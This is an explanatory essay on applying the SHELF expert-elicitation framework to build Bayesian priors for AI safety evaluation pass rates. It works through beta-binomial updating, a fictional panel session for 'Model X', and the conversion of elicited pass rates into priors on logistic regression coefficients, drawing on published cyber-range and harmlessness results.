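# Expert priors for the pass rates of AI safety evaluations: what the SHELF elicitation method can and cannot offer

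## Pass rates, priors and expert judgement

Expert elicitation uses structured questions to turn a person's judgement into a probability distribution. Statisticians use it when a decision cannot wait for data, for instance when a company plans a clinical trial or a regulator weighs a food risk. Companies and public bodies could also use it before they run safety evaluations on new AI models, since the people who know the models usually have some idea of how a test will go. Expressed as probabilities, their expectations could serve as a prior, the starting point of a Bayesian analysis, and the test results would then revise that prior.

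The Sheffield Elicitation Framework (SHELF) is one of the established methods for eliciting expert priors. Nobody appears to have published a study that uses it to elicit priors for the safety evaluation pass rates of a frontier model (one of the most capable of its time). Whether such a study would be worth the effort depends partly on how good the experts are and partly on simple arithmetic about pass rates.

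### What a pass rate counts

In a safety evaluation, testers give a model a set of tasks or prompts under fixed conditions and score each attempt by a rule. The pass rate is the share of attempts that meet the rule. A high pass rate can be good or bad, depending on what counts as a pass.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, built a simulated company network called The Last Ones. To pass, a model must complete a 32-step attack, from reconnaissance to control of the whole network, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts in April 2026. A pass here is bad news, though the network was a soft target because it had no active defenders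 and the model faced no penalty for actions that would trigger alerts. The pass rate also doesn't show how far the failed attempts got. Mythos Preview completed 22 steps on average across all its attempts, and the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 with a pass rate of zero.

Anthropic runs a test of the opposite kind on its own models. It sends them harmful requests in seven languages across 16 policy areas and measures the share of replies that do not help with the harm. This share is called the harmless response rate, and higher is better. In the September 2026 system card (the document a developer publishes about a new model) for Claude Fable 5.1, the rate was 94.67%, give or take 0.73 percentage points, for the model on its own. It was 99.53% on the consumer site claude.ai, where the same model is given a standing set of instructions. A pass rate therefore depends on the setting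 as well as the model, and a forecast needs to specify both.

### Why the samples are small

Ten attempts is normal for a hard test, partly because of the cost. AISI's *HiBayES*, which describes a Bayesian regression package for evaluation results, reports that solving one complex task often costs hundreds of dollars in tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes. Some later figures are lower, and a government could afford a hundred attempts at those prices. According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a run of 100 million tokens on one of the institute's cyber ranges (simulated networks like The Last Ones) cost roughly $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, and $1.19 at list prices with the Chinese model DeepSeek V4-Pro.

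Good tasks are harder to come by than extra attempts at them. *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AISI spent five months designing, building and securing Zero Energy, its hardest range. AISI then tested a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra on it over four days in November 2026. The median successful run lasted 15.4 hours and cost $168. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that the institute's larger suite of narrow cyber tasks contains only six that would take an expert eight hours or more. More attempts at one task give a more precise pass rate for that task, but they do little to help a tester predict the pass rate on the next one.

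Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested how well the usual error bar works for small samples. It is the observed pass rate p plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, where the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n) for n attempts. This formula relies on the central limit theorem (CLT), by which averages of many independent results follow a bell curve. They simulated 80,000 evaluations of 3, 10, 30 or 100 questions, using true pass rates they had chosen, and counted how often the interval contained the true rate. At 100 questions, intervals labelled 95% contained it only 92.5% of the time, and smaller samples did worse.

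The formula fails at the extremes. If a model passes every attempt, or none, then p(1 − p) is zero and the error bar has no width. Anthropic's system card reports that Claude Opus 5 scored 100% on a test of 300 election-related requests that break the company's rules, and gives no margin. Claude Mythos 5.1 (the same underlying model as Fable 5.1) scored 99.67% on the same test, plus or minus 0.66, so the top of its range is above 100%.

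Evaluators do not have to use a prior. For a single model and independent questions, Bowyer and colleagues found that the Wilson interval, a frequentist formula from 1927, performed as well as the Bayesian one. When questions came in clusters, such as several questions about one passage of text, only a Bayesian model that allowed for the clusters had the right coverage at every sample size, of the methods compared. The debate continues, and *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) sets out a frequentist toolkit for small evaluations but concedes that one of its recommended intervals is evidence for the Bayesian side.

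### From prior to posterior

A prior is a probability distribution for an unknown quantity, here the true pass rate θ, before the results are known. The likelihood is the probability of the observed results at each possible value of θ. Multiplying the prior by the likelihood and rescaling so that the probabilities total 1 gives the posterior, the distribution for θ after the results are known.

For pass rates the sum is easy. With s passes in n attempts, the likelihood is proportional to θ^s (1 − θ)^(n − s). A beta prior, written Beta(a, b), is proportional to θ^(a − 1) (1 − θ)^(b − 1). The product has the same shape, so the posterior is Beta(a + s, b + n − s), and its mean is

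(a + s) / (a + b + n).

A Beta(a, b) prior works as if the analyst had already watched the model make a + b attempts and pass a of them. The uniform prior, Beta(1, 1), treats every pass rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely.

With a uniform prior, the 3 passes in 10 on The Last Ones give a Beta(4, 8) posterior, which has a mean of 33% and a 95% interval from 11% to 61%. AISI later tested a newer checkpoint (a later saved version) of Mythos Preview, which passed 6 times in 10. With uniform priors on both rates, the probability that the newer checkpoint has the higher true pass rate is about 90%. Even after 300 harmless replies to 300 harmful requests, a uniform prior leaves about a 5% probability that the true failure rate exceeds 1%.

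Suppose two hypothetical experts had given their views before the April run. One doubted the model and expected a pass rate of around 10%, which Beta(2, 18) could represent. The other thought it would pass about half the time, which Beta(10, 10) could represent. Each prior carries as much weight as 20 attempts.

| Prior | Mean before the run | Mean after 3 passes in 10 | Mean after 300 passes in 1,000 |
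|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform, Beta(1, 1) | 50% | 33.3% | 30.0% |
| Doubtful expert, Beta(2, 18) | 10% | 16.7% | 29.6% |
| Even-chance expert, Beta(10, 10) | 50% | 43.3% | 30.4% |

With a thousand attempts, the choice of expert barely affects the estimated pass rate. With ten, the expert's prior accounts for two thirds of the estimate, and the two experts reach estimates of 17% and 43% from the same results. This influence is a reason both to take the prior seriously and to be wary of it.

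Results on Zero Energy show how badly a prior could mislead. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models solved the range in every completed run, 12 out of 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. (The testers had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the public versions would behave differently.) AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote in a post that Constantin quotes, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer." He did not put a number on that expectation. If it had been the doubtful expert's Beta(2, 18), the prior probability of 12 passes in 12 would have been about one in eleven million, and the posterior mean would still have been only 44%, compared with 93% from a uniform prior. Statisticians call such a clash between prior and results prior–data conflict. On a dangerous-capability test, a prior like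 this errs in the worse direction, because it makes the model look safer than the results do.

Bowyer and colleagues also use uniform priors, for related reasons. They grant that an informative prior, one that carries real beliefs about the model, can tighten the error bars. But getting the best intervals requires knowing the true underlying prior information, which they regard as typically unavailable or unreliable, and an arbitrary choice introduces bias. When they simulated a mismatch between the prior and reality, the Bayesian intervals generally performed at least as well as the usual ones. This result gives little support for using an expert's prior, because the simulations kept the uniform prior and varied the true pass rates, so they never tested a confident prior that was wrong. *Don't Pass@k* (2025) proposes a slightly more permissive Bayesian framework that allows analysts to reuse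 prior evidence "when justified", though an expert's forecast would need its own justification.

### Log-odds and logistic regression

Evaluators often want to know how a pass rate moves when the model gets better tools or a larger budget. Percentages are awkward for this, because they stop at 0 and 100. Log-odds have no such limits. The odds of a pass are p/(1 − p), and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds: −2.2 for a pass rate of 10%, 0 for 50%, and +2.2 for 90%. Logistic regression adds up effects on this scale:

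log-odds of a pass = β₀ + β₁ × (1 with better tools, 0 without).

Suppose a model passes 10% of the time without the tools and 30% with them. Its log-odds of passing rise from −2.20 to −0.85, so the regression coefficient β₁ is 1.35. If the same coefficient holds for a model that starts at 50%, the tools raise its pass rate to 79%. The odds grow by a factor of 3.9 in both cases, but the pass rate rises by 20 percentage points in the first and 29 in the second.

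This model can also fail on small evaluations. GPT-5.6 Sol had no passes on Zero Energy and GPT-6.2 Astra had no failures, so the best-fitting coefficient for the difference between them is infinite. A prior keeps the estimate finite, and it also largely determines the estimate's size, because results this lopsided can rule out small effects but cannot distinguish a large effect from an enormous one. Few experts will have an opinion about a coefficient of 1.35, so it is natural to ask them for pass rates and derive the coefficient's prior from their answers.

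### Two kinds of elicitation

People who test AI models already use the word "elicitation" to mean capability elicitation, which is getting the best performance out of the model under test through prompts, tools, fine-tuning or more computation. AISI used the word in this sense when it wrote in its comparison of open and closed models that it "didn't pursue specific elicitation". It was admitting that its figures probably understate what the open models can do. Here, "expert elicitation" always means questioning people.

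A pass rate depends on how hard the testers try, so an expert who predicts one has to take that effort into account. In a study of seven models on two cyber ranges, AISI found that raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, and that doing so took no particular technical skill. Larger budgets also helped in AISI's work on separate cyber tasks, where newer models gained more from them than older ones. AISI sometimes limits performance deliberately, capping its narrow tasks at 2.5 million tokens so that it can compare models over time. Without the cap, success rates are too high for it to calculate the length of task a model can handle.

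"What will Mythos Preview's pass rate be?" is therefore a poor question to put to an expert, because it leaves out the checkpoint, the tools and the budget. An expert can only give a usable answer about a design point, meaning one fully specified test condition. Someone who predicted the model's ability perfectly but assumed the wrong token budget would still get the pass rate wrong.

### SHELF and the question it raises

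SHELF is a package of documents, templates and software for eliciting probability distributions, usually from a group of experts led by a facilitator. Tony O'Hagan and Jeremy Oakley developed it, originally at the University of Sheffield. The main prompt came from discussions in a project on Bayesian analysis in microbial risk assessment, led by Helen Clough of the University of Liverpool and Marc Kennedy of the Food and Environment Research Agency. O'Hagan and Oakley saw a growing demand for elicitation but little training for facilitators, so they wrote the materials so that an untrained facilitator could run a competent session by following them closely. The package is still maintained, and a new version of its R software came out in April 2026.

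Oakley's *Expert elicitation* describes the difficulty of helping experts think about uncertainty without too much or too little confidence, and of building a whole distribution from a few simple judgements. Oakley notes that the results can serve as priors in Bayesian analysis, but is more interested in problems where there are no data and judgement has to be used instead. A safety evaluation falls somewhere between these cases because it will produce data, often within days, but not much.

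The proposal therefore raises questions beyond which values to choose for a and b. It is unclear whether predictions that experts make before a run could serve as the prior for analysing it, and whether the analysis would be better than one with a uniform prior. It is also unclear whose predictions should count, because the people who know most about an unreleased model tend to work for the company that built it, and that company has an interest in the result.

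## How a SHELF session would run for a safety evaluation

In a SHELF session, a small group of experts make private judgements and then agree on one probability distribution, often within a day. O'Hagan (2019), in *Expert Knowledge Elicitation*, describes a session from July 2014 that was part of a project for the UK Department of Health. Five experts, including an epidemiologist and a director of public health, judged how the rate of long-term illness among people aged 85 and over would change by 2035. They spent the morning on training, a practice exercise and the evidence, and started on the question itself at 14:15.

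Suppose testers plan to run a new model, Model X, on 40 cyber tasks as a safety evaluation. Model X, the experts and their figures are fictional, but the steps are SHELF's.

### Wording the question

All the experts have to agree on a definition of the quantity, or they may end up answering different questions. Hemming, Burgman and colleagues, in *A Practical Guide to Structured Expert Elicitation using the IDEA Protocol*, advise organisers to have at least two subject experts from outside the group check the draft. They also prefer questions about frequencies ("how many in 100"), which leave less room for misunderstanding. For Model X, the question could read:

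> The 1 March checkpoint of Model X will attempt each of the 40 attached tasks once. It will have a command line, no internet access and a limit of 10 million tokens per attempt. An attempt passes if a script confirms that the model submitted the task's secret code within the limit. Refusals count as failures. If the testers repeated the evaluation a very large number of times, how many attempts in every 100 would pass?

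Each detail closes off a different misreading.

| Detail | Setting for Model X | What could go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | 1 March checkpoint | A later checkpoint may do better, as Mythos Preview's did |
| Tools | Command line, no internet | Experts may each picture the tools they use themselves |
| Attempts | One per task | With a 30% chance per attempt, five tries give an 83% chance of at least one pass |
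| Token budget | 10 million per attempt | Larger budgets tend to raise the pass rate |
| Grader | Script that checks a code | A human or AI grader might give credit for partial progress |
| Refusals | Count as failures | If 27 attempts in 100 pass and 10 are refusals, leaving out the refusals turns 27% into 30% |

The last sentence of the question specifies the long-run pass rate because the score of a single run depends partly on luck. *Technical Support Document 26* (Oakley, Ren and colleagues, 2025), written for NICE, the body that assesses medicines for the NHS in England, explains the difference using patient survival. How long one future patient will survive depends partly on chance, which no amount of knowledge can remove. The share of all patients who will survive ten years is a single number, and an expert is uncertain about it only because they lack knowledge.

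If Model X's true pass rate were 30%, luck alone would usually put its score anywhere from 7 to 17 passes out of 40. The likelihood already allows for this luck, so a prior built from predicted scores would count it twice. An expert who knew for certain that the rate was 30% would still predict a spread of scores. An analyst who used that spread as the prior would give this perfect knowledge the weight of only about 39 attempts. (These figures treat the tasks as equally hard. If some are nearly certain passes and others nearly impossible, luck matters less.)

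The rate also applies only to these 40 tasks. If the testers want to know how Model X would do on other tasks of the same kind, they need to ask a separate question, and the experts should be less certain of the answer.

### Choosing the experts

O'Hagan recommends four to eight experts who will listen to each other. Someone with very fixed opinions, however senior, may contribute better in writing. Inviting anyone who will naturally defer to another participant is also unwise, so a session for Model X would not include both a team leader and a junior colleague.

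SHELF's first form lists the participants, their expertise, their training and any conflicts of interest. Oakley and colleagues accept that a panel on a new medicine needs people who have used it, even though those people may be enthusiasts or have ties to the company. They warn against relying on a list of experts who already work with the company, but an unreleased AI model may have no users outside its developer. The developer's staff can easily declare their interest on the form, but declaring it does not correct their judgement.

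Suitable people are also scarce. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop of 22 experts, who thought that meaningful estimates require both deep knowledge of a field, such as cybersecurity, and a good understanding of AI development. They said that few people have both, though Jackson, Raman and colleagues expect knowledge of how AI systems work in practice to spread. SHELF can partly make up for the shortage, because a specialist in hacking and a specialist in testing models can explain their reasoning to each other before the group settles on an answer.

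The panel for Model X has five members: a government evaluator, a penetration tester (someone paid to break into systems), an employee of the developer, an academic who designs benchmarks, and a forecaster.

### Evidence and training

Before the session, the organisers put the most relevant evidence into a dossier, and the experts add anything missing. The dossier is meant to keep the experts from relying on whatever comes to mind most easily, such as one spectacular demonstration. Model X's dossier would include the tasks, earlier models' results on similar tasks, and the known effects of larger token budgets.

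Specialists disagree about when to show experts the evidence dossier. In SHELF, the group reviews it before making any judgements. Hemming and colleagues would hold background information back until the experts have made their first estimates, because people can anchor on a number even when it is irrelevant. *Comparing Methods of Expert Elicitation for Treatment Effect or Borrowing Parameters* (Morgan, Wason and colleagues, 2025), a review of elicitation for clinical trials, mentions a related worry that experts may treat the session as a test in which they have to match the dossier. To counter this, one group of researchers told experts there were many good reasons to disagree with the evidence.

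For AI, an out-of-date dossier is a bigger problem. Hemming and colleagues allow two weeks to four months for preparation and another two to six weeks for the elicitation. AISI's test of GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy took four days, and a dossier that stopped at GPT-5.6 Sol would have suggested a very low pass rate. A standing panel with a dossier updated weekly could respond faster, but it would be expensive. Participants in the workshop that Jackson and colleagues describe already thought that AI evaluation and risk modelling had too few resources to keep up.

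Secrecy is also a problem, because experts can't judge the difficulty of tasks they haven't seen, but leaked tasks may end up in the training data of later models. Confidentiality agreements would let the panel see the tasks, and Hemming and colleagues note that organisers may need the owner's permission to use unpublished data. The written record is harder to protect because it is meant for outsiders. SHELF's second form records the definition, evidence and arguments, without saying who argued what, so that outsiders can decide whether to adopt the result. If the testers have to redact much of the form, outsiders will have little information on which to base that decision.

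SHELF's training should need few changes for a safety evaluation. Its online course covers the judgements experts have to make, and the group can practise on an older model whose result only the facilitator knows. Skipping training is risky. When the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) first tried a remote elicitation, it emailed its experts detailed instructions, and their answers showed that they had either not read or not understood them.

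### Private judgements

Each expert first writes down a plausible range for the pass rate. The facilitator then tests the limits. For example, if the government evaluator's upper limit is 70%, the facilitator asks how the evaluator would react to a report that the true rate was 75%. The limit can stay if the evaluator would naturally suspect a mistake in the report, and should go up if 75% seems surprising but possible.

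Experts next give the median, the value that the true rate is equally likely to fall above or below. They then give the quartiles, which divide each half into two equally likely parts. They can also give tertiles, which divide the whole range into three equally likely parts.

| Expert | Lowest plausible | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile | Highest plausible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (government evaluator) | 15% | 30% | 38% | 47% | 70% |
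| B (penetration tester) | 2% | 8% | 14% | 22% | 45% |
| C (developer's employee) | 20% | 42% | 50% | 58% | 80% |
| D (benchmark designer) | 10% | 22% | 30% | 40% | 65% |
| E (forecaster) | 5% | 20% | 32% | 45% | 75% |

O'Hagan has a good reason for not asking for a 95% interval. He asked people on a training course how long a taxi journey to Heathrow might take. Some gave a time they were 95% sure it would not exceed, and others gave a time they were "almost sure" it would not exceed. Both groups averaged about 90 minutes, which suggests that people don't distinguish well between different degrees of "very likely", though this was a single small sample.

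SHELF also has a roulette method, in which experts place counters in bins to build a histogram. People find it easy, but they tend to spread their counters too evenly, and the choice of bins affects the answer. When O'Hagan asked a class how many medals China would win at the next Olympics, those who saw "fewer than 60" as one category gave it an average probability of 7.7%, while those who saw the same range split into two categories gave it 10.4%. SHELF's guidance therefore recommends quartiles or tertiles.

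### The rational impartial observer

The facilitator now shows everyone the five sets of figures and asks the experts to explain their differences. Suppose C relied on the developer's internal tests, which used better tools and ten times as many tokens. B has watched earlier models get stuck halfway through long attacks, and D points out that many of the 40 tasks are short. B and C both move their figures towards the middle, but they still disagree.

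In SHELF, the experts judge what a rational impartial observer, or RIO, might reasonably believe about Model X after seeing their judgements and hearing the discussion. They do not have to agree with each other about Model X. RIO would see some merit in every expert's opinion, but would give more weight to the more convincing arguments. O'Hagan's case for using RIO starts from the question "Whose probability distribution is this?" A prior should express somebody's beliefs. The RIO distribution expresses the beliefs of one observer, though a fictional one, while an average of five people's distributions may not match the beliefs of any of them.

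O'Hagan reports that none of his groups has ever failed to agree on RIO's distribution. This is encouraging, but he is one of the procedure's inventors, and a group can agree on a bad answer. Morgan and colleagues warn that confident people can dominate the discussion and that a group can split into camps.

O'Hagan recommends asking a different type of question in the group stage, so that the experts don't just negotiate a compromise between their medians. The facilitator picks three pass rates and asks for RIO's probability that the rate is above or below each one. Model X's panel agrees on a 20% probability that the rate is below 20%, a 55% probability that it is below 35%, and a 20% probability that it is above 45%.

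The facilitator should challenge the last figure, because A, C and E had each given at least a 25% probability to a rate above 45% before the discussion. The group replies that C had assumed a larger budget than the question allows, and the record should include this reply. In O'Hagan's own 2014 record, the group gave a probability of 20% to an outcome to which only one expert had given less than 25%. The experts had their reasons, but nobody wrote them down, and O'Hagan concedes that a reader "will rightly wonder" whether the judgement is defensible.

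### Fitting a distribution and checking it

Three probabilities do not make a full distribution, so software has to fill in the rest. As Oakley and colleagues explain, it takes a family of curves, such as the beta distributions, and looks for the member that minimises

Σ (pᵢ − F(xᵢ))²,

where pᵢ is the probability the experts gave to a value below xᵢ, and F(xᵢ) is the probability the curve gives. For Model X, Beta(3, 6) comes close. It gives 20%, 57% and 22% where the experts gave 20%, 55% and 20%.

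The facilitator then tells the experts that the curve also implies a 5% chance that the pass rate is below 11% and a 5% chance that it is above 60%. If they find this unreasonable, they can change their judgements or try another family of distributions.

The experts can also check how many attempts the prior is worth. Beta(3, 6) is equivalent to nine attempts with three passes, which seems modest for five specialists. In a more worrying example from Oakley and colleagues, an expert who puts a survival rate at 5%, and is 99% sure that it lies between 3% and 7%, is implicitly claiming as much information as 948 observed patients would provide. They advise caution in both directions, since some knowledge doesn't come from counting cases.

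Suppose Model X then passes 22 of the 40 tasks. The panel's prior gives an estimated pass rate of 51%, compared with 55% from a uniform prior. *Fast Bayesian Methods for Uncertainty Quantification in Sparse AI Evaluation* (2026) sets the mean of a beta prior from public results and gives the prior the weight of two attempts, without consulting anyone. If public results suggested 30%, this method would give 54%. A day of five experts' time has therefore moved the estimate by three or four percentage points. That is hard to justify with 40 results, unless the panel knows something important that public results don't show. A panel is easier to justify for a test with only five or ten attempts.

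### Delphi and IDEA

Other protocols keep the experts' estimates separate and combine them with a formula. In the Delphi method, experts answer anonymously, see a summary of the group's answers, and answer again. There is no standard definition of when they have reached consensus. *Recommendations on the Use of Structured Expert Elicitation Protocols* (Soares, Colson and colleagues, 2024) reports thresholds from 51% to 80% agreement for single estimates. EFSA's version avoids the problem by stopping after a fixed number of rounds and averaging the experts' distributions. Delphi suits experts in different countries, and anonymity lets a junior employee contradict a famous professor without embarrassment. But the experts have little chance to question each other, so C's mistake about the token budget could go uncorrected.

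IDEA, which stands for Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate, adds a proper discussion. The experts make private estimates, discuss them with a facilitator, and then make new private estimates, which an analyst averages. They use the discussion to share evidence and clear up misunderstandings, and they don't have to agree. In an example from Hemming and colleagues, experts estimated starfish numbers on part of the Great Barrier Reef. One expert's first answer was so high that the group average was 10.16, although everyone else had said 0.5 or less. After the discussion, three experts revised their answers and the average fell to 0.32, much closer to the true figure of 0.14.

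IDEA asks each expert for a lowest value, a highest value, a best guess, and their confidence that the range contains the truth. An analyst then rescales all the ranges to the same confidence level. If an expert gives a range of 20% to 60%, a best guess of 35% and a confidence of 60%, rescaling to 80% confidence gives a range of 15% to 68%. This makes experts easier to compare, but it does not produce a probability distribution, and Hemming and colleagues say that nobody has yet developed a standard way to fit one. An evaluator who needs a prior would have to add assumptions.

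Oakley and colleagues point out that averaging also complicates Bayesian analysis, because the result depends on whether the averaging comes before or after the update. With the doubtful expert's Beta(2, 18), the even-chance expert's Beta(10, 10) and the 3 passes in 10 on The Last Ones, updating each prior and then averaging the results gives a pass rate of 30%. Averaging the priors first and then updating gives 34%, because the update gives more weight to the expert who predicted the data better. Neither order is obviously right. SHELF avoids the choice because it produces a single prior.

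### What clinical trials use

The closest record of these methods being used to elicit priors comes from clinical trials. Morgan and colleagues searched three databases in October 2024 and found 41 publications from 1996 onwards that elicited priors for treatment effects or for how much to borrow from earlier data. More than half used some version of SHELF. Most groups either agreed on a consensus distribution or averaged their experts' distributions. It is unclear which was more common, because the review's text gives 12 publications for consensus and 17 for averaging, but its reference lists contain 13 and 10.

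Many of these studies left out parts of the protocol. Only 22 of the 41 reported training their experts, and few explained how many experts they had chosen or why. The roulette method was popular, although SHELF advises against it. Most studies fitted a standard distribution, but only one reported comparing several, and researchers often seem to have kept a poorly fitting curve because it was mathematically convenient. An AI developer that said it had "used SHELF" would therefore not be telling outsiders much unless it also published the completed forms.

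SHELF's popularity is not evidence that its priors are accurate. O'Hagan says that nobody can tell which of the leading protocols is best, because a fair experiment would need many experts, random allocation and many questions, and the true answers rarely become known. AI evaluations would remove the last obstacle because they produce results within days.

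## From predicted pass rates to priors on regression coefficients

A session like the one for Model X gives a prior for one pass rate. A Bayesian regression needs a prior for every coefficient, so the analyst has to convert the experts' predicted pass rates into coefficient priors.

### The models that need priors

HiBayES, the package that AISI released in 2025, starts from logistic regression with any number of features:

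Yᵢ ~ Binomial(1, pᵢ)

logit(pᵢ) = β₀ + β₁X₁ᵢ + … + βₖXₖᵢ

Here Yᵢ is 1 if attempt i passes and 0 if it fails, the Xs describe the test conditions, and logit(p) is the log-odds. The sign ~ means "has the distribution".

HiBayES also lets related results inform each other. In one example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 1,257 coding questions and 6,768 reasoning questions. Each domain has its own log-odds, and the log-odds come from a shared bell curve:

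logit(pⱼ) = domainⱼ, with domainⱼ ~ Normal(μ, σ).

The shared curve pulls the domains' estimates towards each other, most strongly where a domain has few results. AISI estimated 47% for coding and 84% for reasoning, and put overall performance midway between them. A plain average over all the questions would have been 78%, because there were five times as many reasoning questions as coding questions.

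For the overall level, AISI's default prior is Normal(0, 1), a bell curve on the log-odds scale with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. On its own, this puts 95% of the probability on pass rates between 12% and 88%. It gives a rate below 10% only a 1.4% chance, which is a poor fit for hard dangerous-capability tests that most models fail. (AISI's full models add further terms, which widen the range.)

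AISI does not present this default as the best possible choice, and it argues that a uniform prior is often unreasonable. Evaluators have usually seen models from the same family or results on similar tests, and they know that hard tasks have lower pass rates than easy ones. AISI recommends mildly informative priors and a prior predictive check, in which the analyst simulates results from the prior alone and checks whether they look sensible. It also suggests using the posterior from one evaluation as the prior for the next. Expert elicitation would be a more formal way to use the same experience, and experts could also account for changes since the last evaluation.

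Another of AISI's examples has coefficients that an expert might help set priors for. AISI ran four models on GAIA, a benchmark of 165 tasks for AI agents, with about 10 attempts per task, and varied the reasoning effort of two of them. More effort helped OpenAI's o3-mini at every level of difficulty. It helped o1 on easy and medium tasks but had no clear effect on hard ones. The priors for these effects were centred on zero, which made extra effort as likely to hurt performance as to help it, an assumption few people who had used reasoning models would have shared.

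The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has taken a similar approach. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, distinguish accuracy on a fixed benchmark from accuracy on all the questions that might have been in it. They estimate the second with generalized linear mixed models, which add a term for each question's difficulty to a regression like the one above. They tested 22 frontier AI models on three benchmarks. According to NIST's *New Report*, which summarises the work, mixed models gave more precise estimates than methods without a regression but needed more assumptions. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* fits mixed models to safety benchmarks, with a separate term for each prompt, and reports effects as odds ratios (e^β, the factor by which the odds are multiplied).

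NIST found that on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, the question writers' difficulty labels were only weakly related to how difficult the questions were for models. NIST suggests that people and models may find different questions hard, or that the labels may be wrong even for people. In either case, an expert who judges a task by how hard it looks could predict the pass rate badly.

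### Why experts should not state coefficients

A coefficient is hard to judge partly because its meaning depends on how the analyst sets up the regression. Suppose the regression includes the token budget, measured as the base-10 logarithm of the number of tokens. The intercept β₀ is then the log-odds of a pass with a budget of one token, about which nobody has a useful opinion. If the analyst subtracts 7 from the logarithm, β₀ becomes the log-odds of a pass with a budget of 10 million tokens. The two regressions make identical predictions, but the expert would have to give a different answer for β₀ in each.

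Hartmann, Agiashvili and colleagues (2020), in *Flexible Prior Elicitation via the Prior Predictive Distribution*, warn that experts who judge one parameter at a time often end up with an unreasonable joint prior. They prefer predictive elicitation, which asks about observable results, and compared the two approaches with five doctoral students in computer science. They chose human growth as the subject because they assumed everyone knows roughly how tall people are. The students gave probabilities for male height at four ages and also judged the parameters of a growth model directly.

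All five students felt more comfortable with the questions about height and more confident in the resulting priors. For the one student whose figures appear in the main text, predictive elicitation gave a height around the adolescent growth spurt of 162.8 cm, close to the reference value of 162.9, while direct questioning gave 129.1. But for one of the growth-rate parameters, predictive elicitation gave 3.3, while the reference value and the direct answer were both 1.2. Five students are too few to establish which method is more accurate, and feeling comfortable with a question doesn't make the answer accurate. The case for asking about pass rates rests more on the problems with asking about coefficients than on these results.

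### The conditional means prior

Edward Bedrick, Ronald Christensen and Wesley Johnson published a way to make the conversion in 1996. They called the result a conditional means prior, because the expert judges the mean outcome under given conditions. For a pass/fail test, that mean is the long-run pass rate. *Prior Elicitation for Generalised Linear Models and Extensions* (Hosack, 2023) reviews and extends their method.

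Suppose the regression has k coefficients. The expert judges the pass rate at k design points, and the analyst converts each rate to log-odds, η. The regression says that

η = Xβ,

where X is a matrix with a row for each design point and a column for each coefficient. If no row of X can be built from the others, X has an inverse, and the analyst can solve for the coefficients:

β = X⁻¹η.

The expert is uncertain about η, so the analyst describes it with a multivariate bell curve. Its means are m, and its covariance matrix V records how uncertain each judgement is and how the judgements move together. Each coefficient is a weighted sum of the log-odds, so the coefficients also follow a bell curve, with

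mean X⁻¹m and covariance X⁻¹V(X⁻¹)ᵀ.

The weights appear twice in the covariance because doubling a quantity quadruples its variance. (The ᵀ swaps a matrix's rows and columns.)

The method also works with distributions that aren't normal. Hosack notes that Denham and Mengersen (2007) drew random values from an expert's beta distributions and used them to build a prior for a logistic regression. An analyst could do the same with the beta distributions from a SHELF session by drawing a pass rate for each design point, converting the rates to log-odds, multiplying them by X⁻¹, and repeating this a few thousand times.

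The analyst must choose the design points carefully. If every question with better tools also has a bigger budget, X has no inverse and the two effects cannot be separated. Design points that are too close together are nearly as bad. An expert could compare budgets of 10 million and 12 million tokens, but the analyst would have to multiply the difference by about 13 to get the effect of a tenfold increase, and the expert's uncertainty would grow by the same factor. Budgets of 10 million and 100 million tokens need no multiplication. But if the design points are very far apart, the expert may have no experience of them.

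### A worked example

Suppose testers will run one model with basic tools and with full tools, keeping the tasks and the token budget the same. An expert gives a median and quartiles for the long-run pass rate with each set of tools.

| | Basic tools | Full tools |
|---|---|---|
| Median pass rate | 20% | 40% |
| Quartiles | 12% and 31% | 27% and 55% |
| Median, as log-odds | −1.39 | −0.41 |
| Quartiles, as log-odds | −1.99 and −0.80 | −0.99 and 0.20 |
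| Standard deviation of the log-odds | 0.88 | 0.89 |

The quartiles of a normal distribution lie 0.674 standard deviations from its mean, so the analyst gets each standard deviation by dividing half the distance between the quartiles by 0.674. The medians fall almost exactly halfway between the quartiles on the log-odds scale, which suggests that a normal distribution is a reasonable fit.

The regression has an intercept β₀ and a tools coefficient β₁. The rows of X are (1, 0) for basic tools and (1, 1) for full tools, and the rows of X⁻¹ are (1, 0) and (−1, 1). Therefore β₀ is the log-odds with basic tools, and β₁ is the log-odds with full tools minus the log-odds with basic tools. The mean of β₁ is −0.41 − (−1.39) = 0.98, which corresponds to an odds ratio of about 2.7.

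The uncertainty of the difference depends on something the expert has not yet said. If s₁ and s₂ are the two standard deviations and ρ is the correlation between the judgements, then

variance of β₁ = s₁² + s₂² − 2ρs₁s₂.

If the judgements are independent, ρ is 0 and the standard deviation of β₁ is 1.25, so the prior gives a 22% chance that better tools lower the pass rate. If ρ is 0.8, the standard deviation falls to 0.56 and the chance falls to 4%. The elicited medians and quartiles are the same in both cases.

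Bedrick, Christensen and Johnson assumed independent priors at the design points and gave advice on choosing points that make this plausible. Independence isn't plausible here, because the expert is probably most uncertain about how capable the AI model is. If the model is more capable than expected, both pass rates will be higher.

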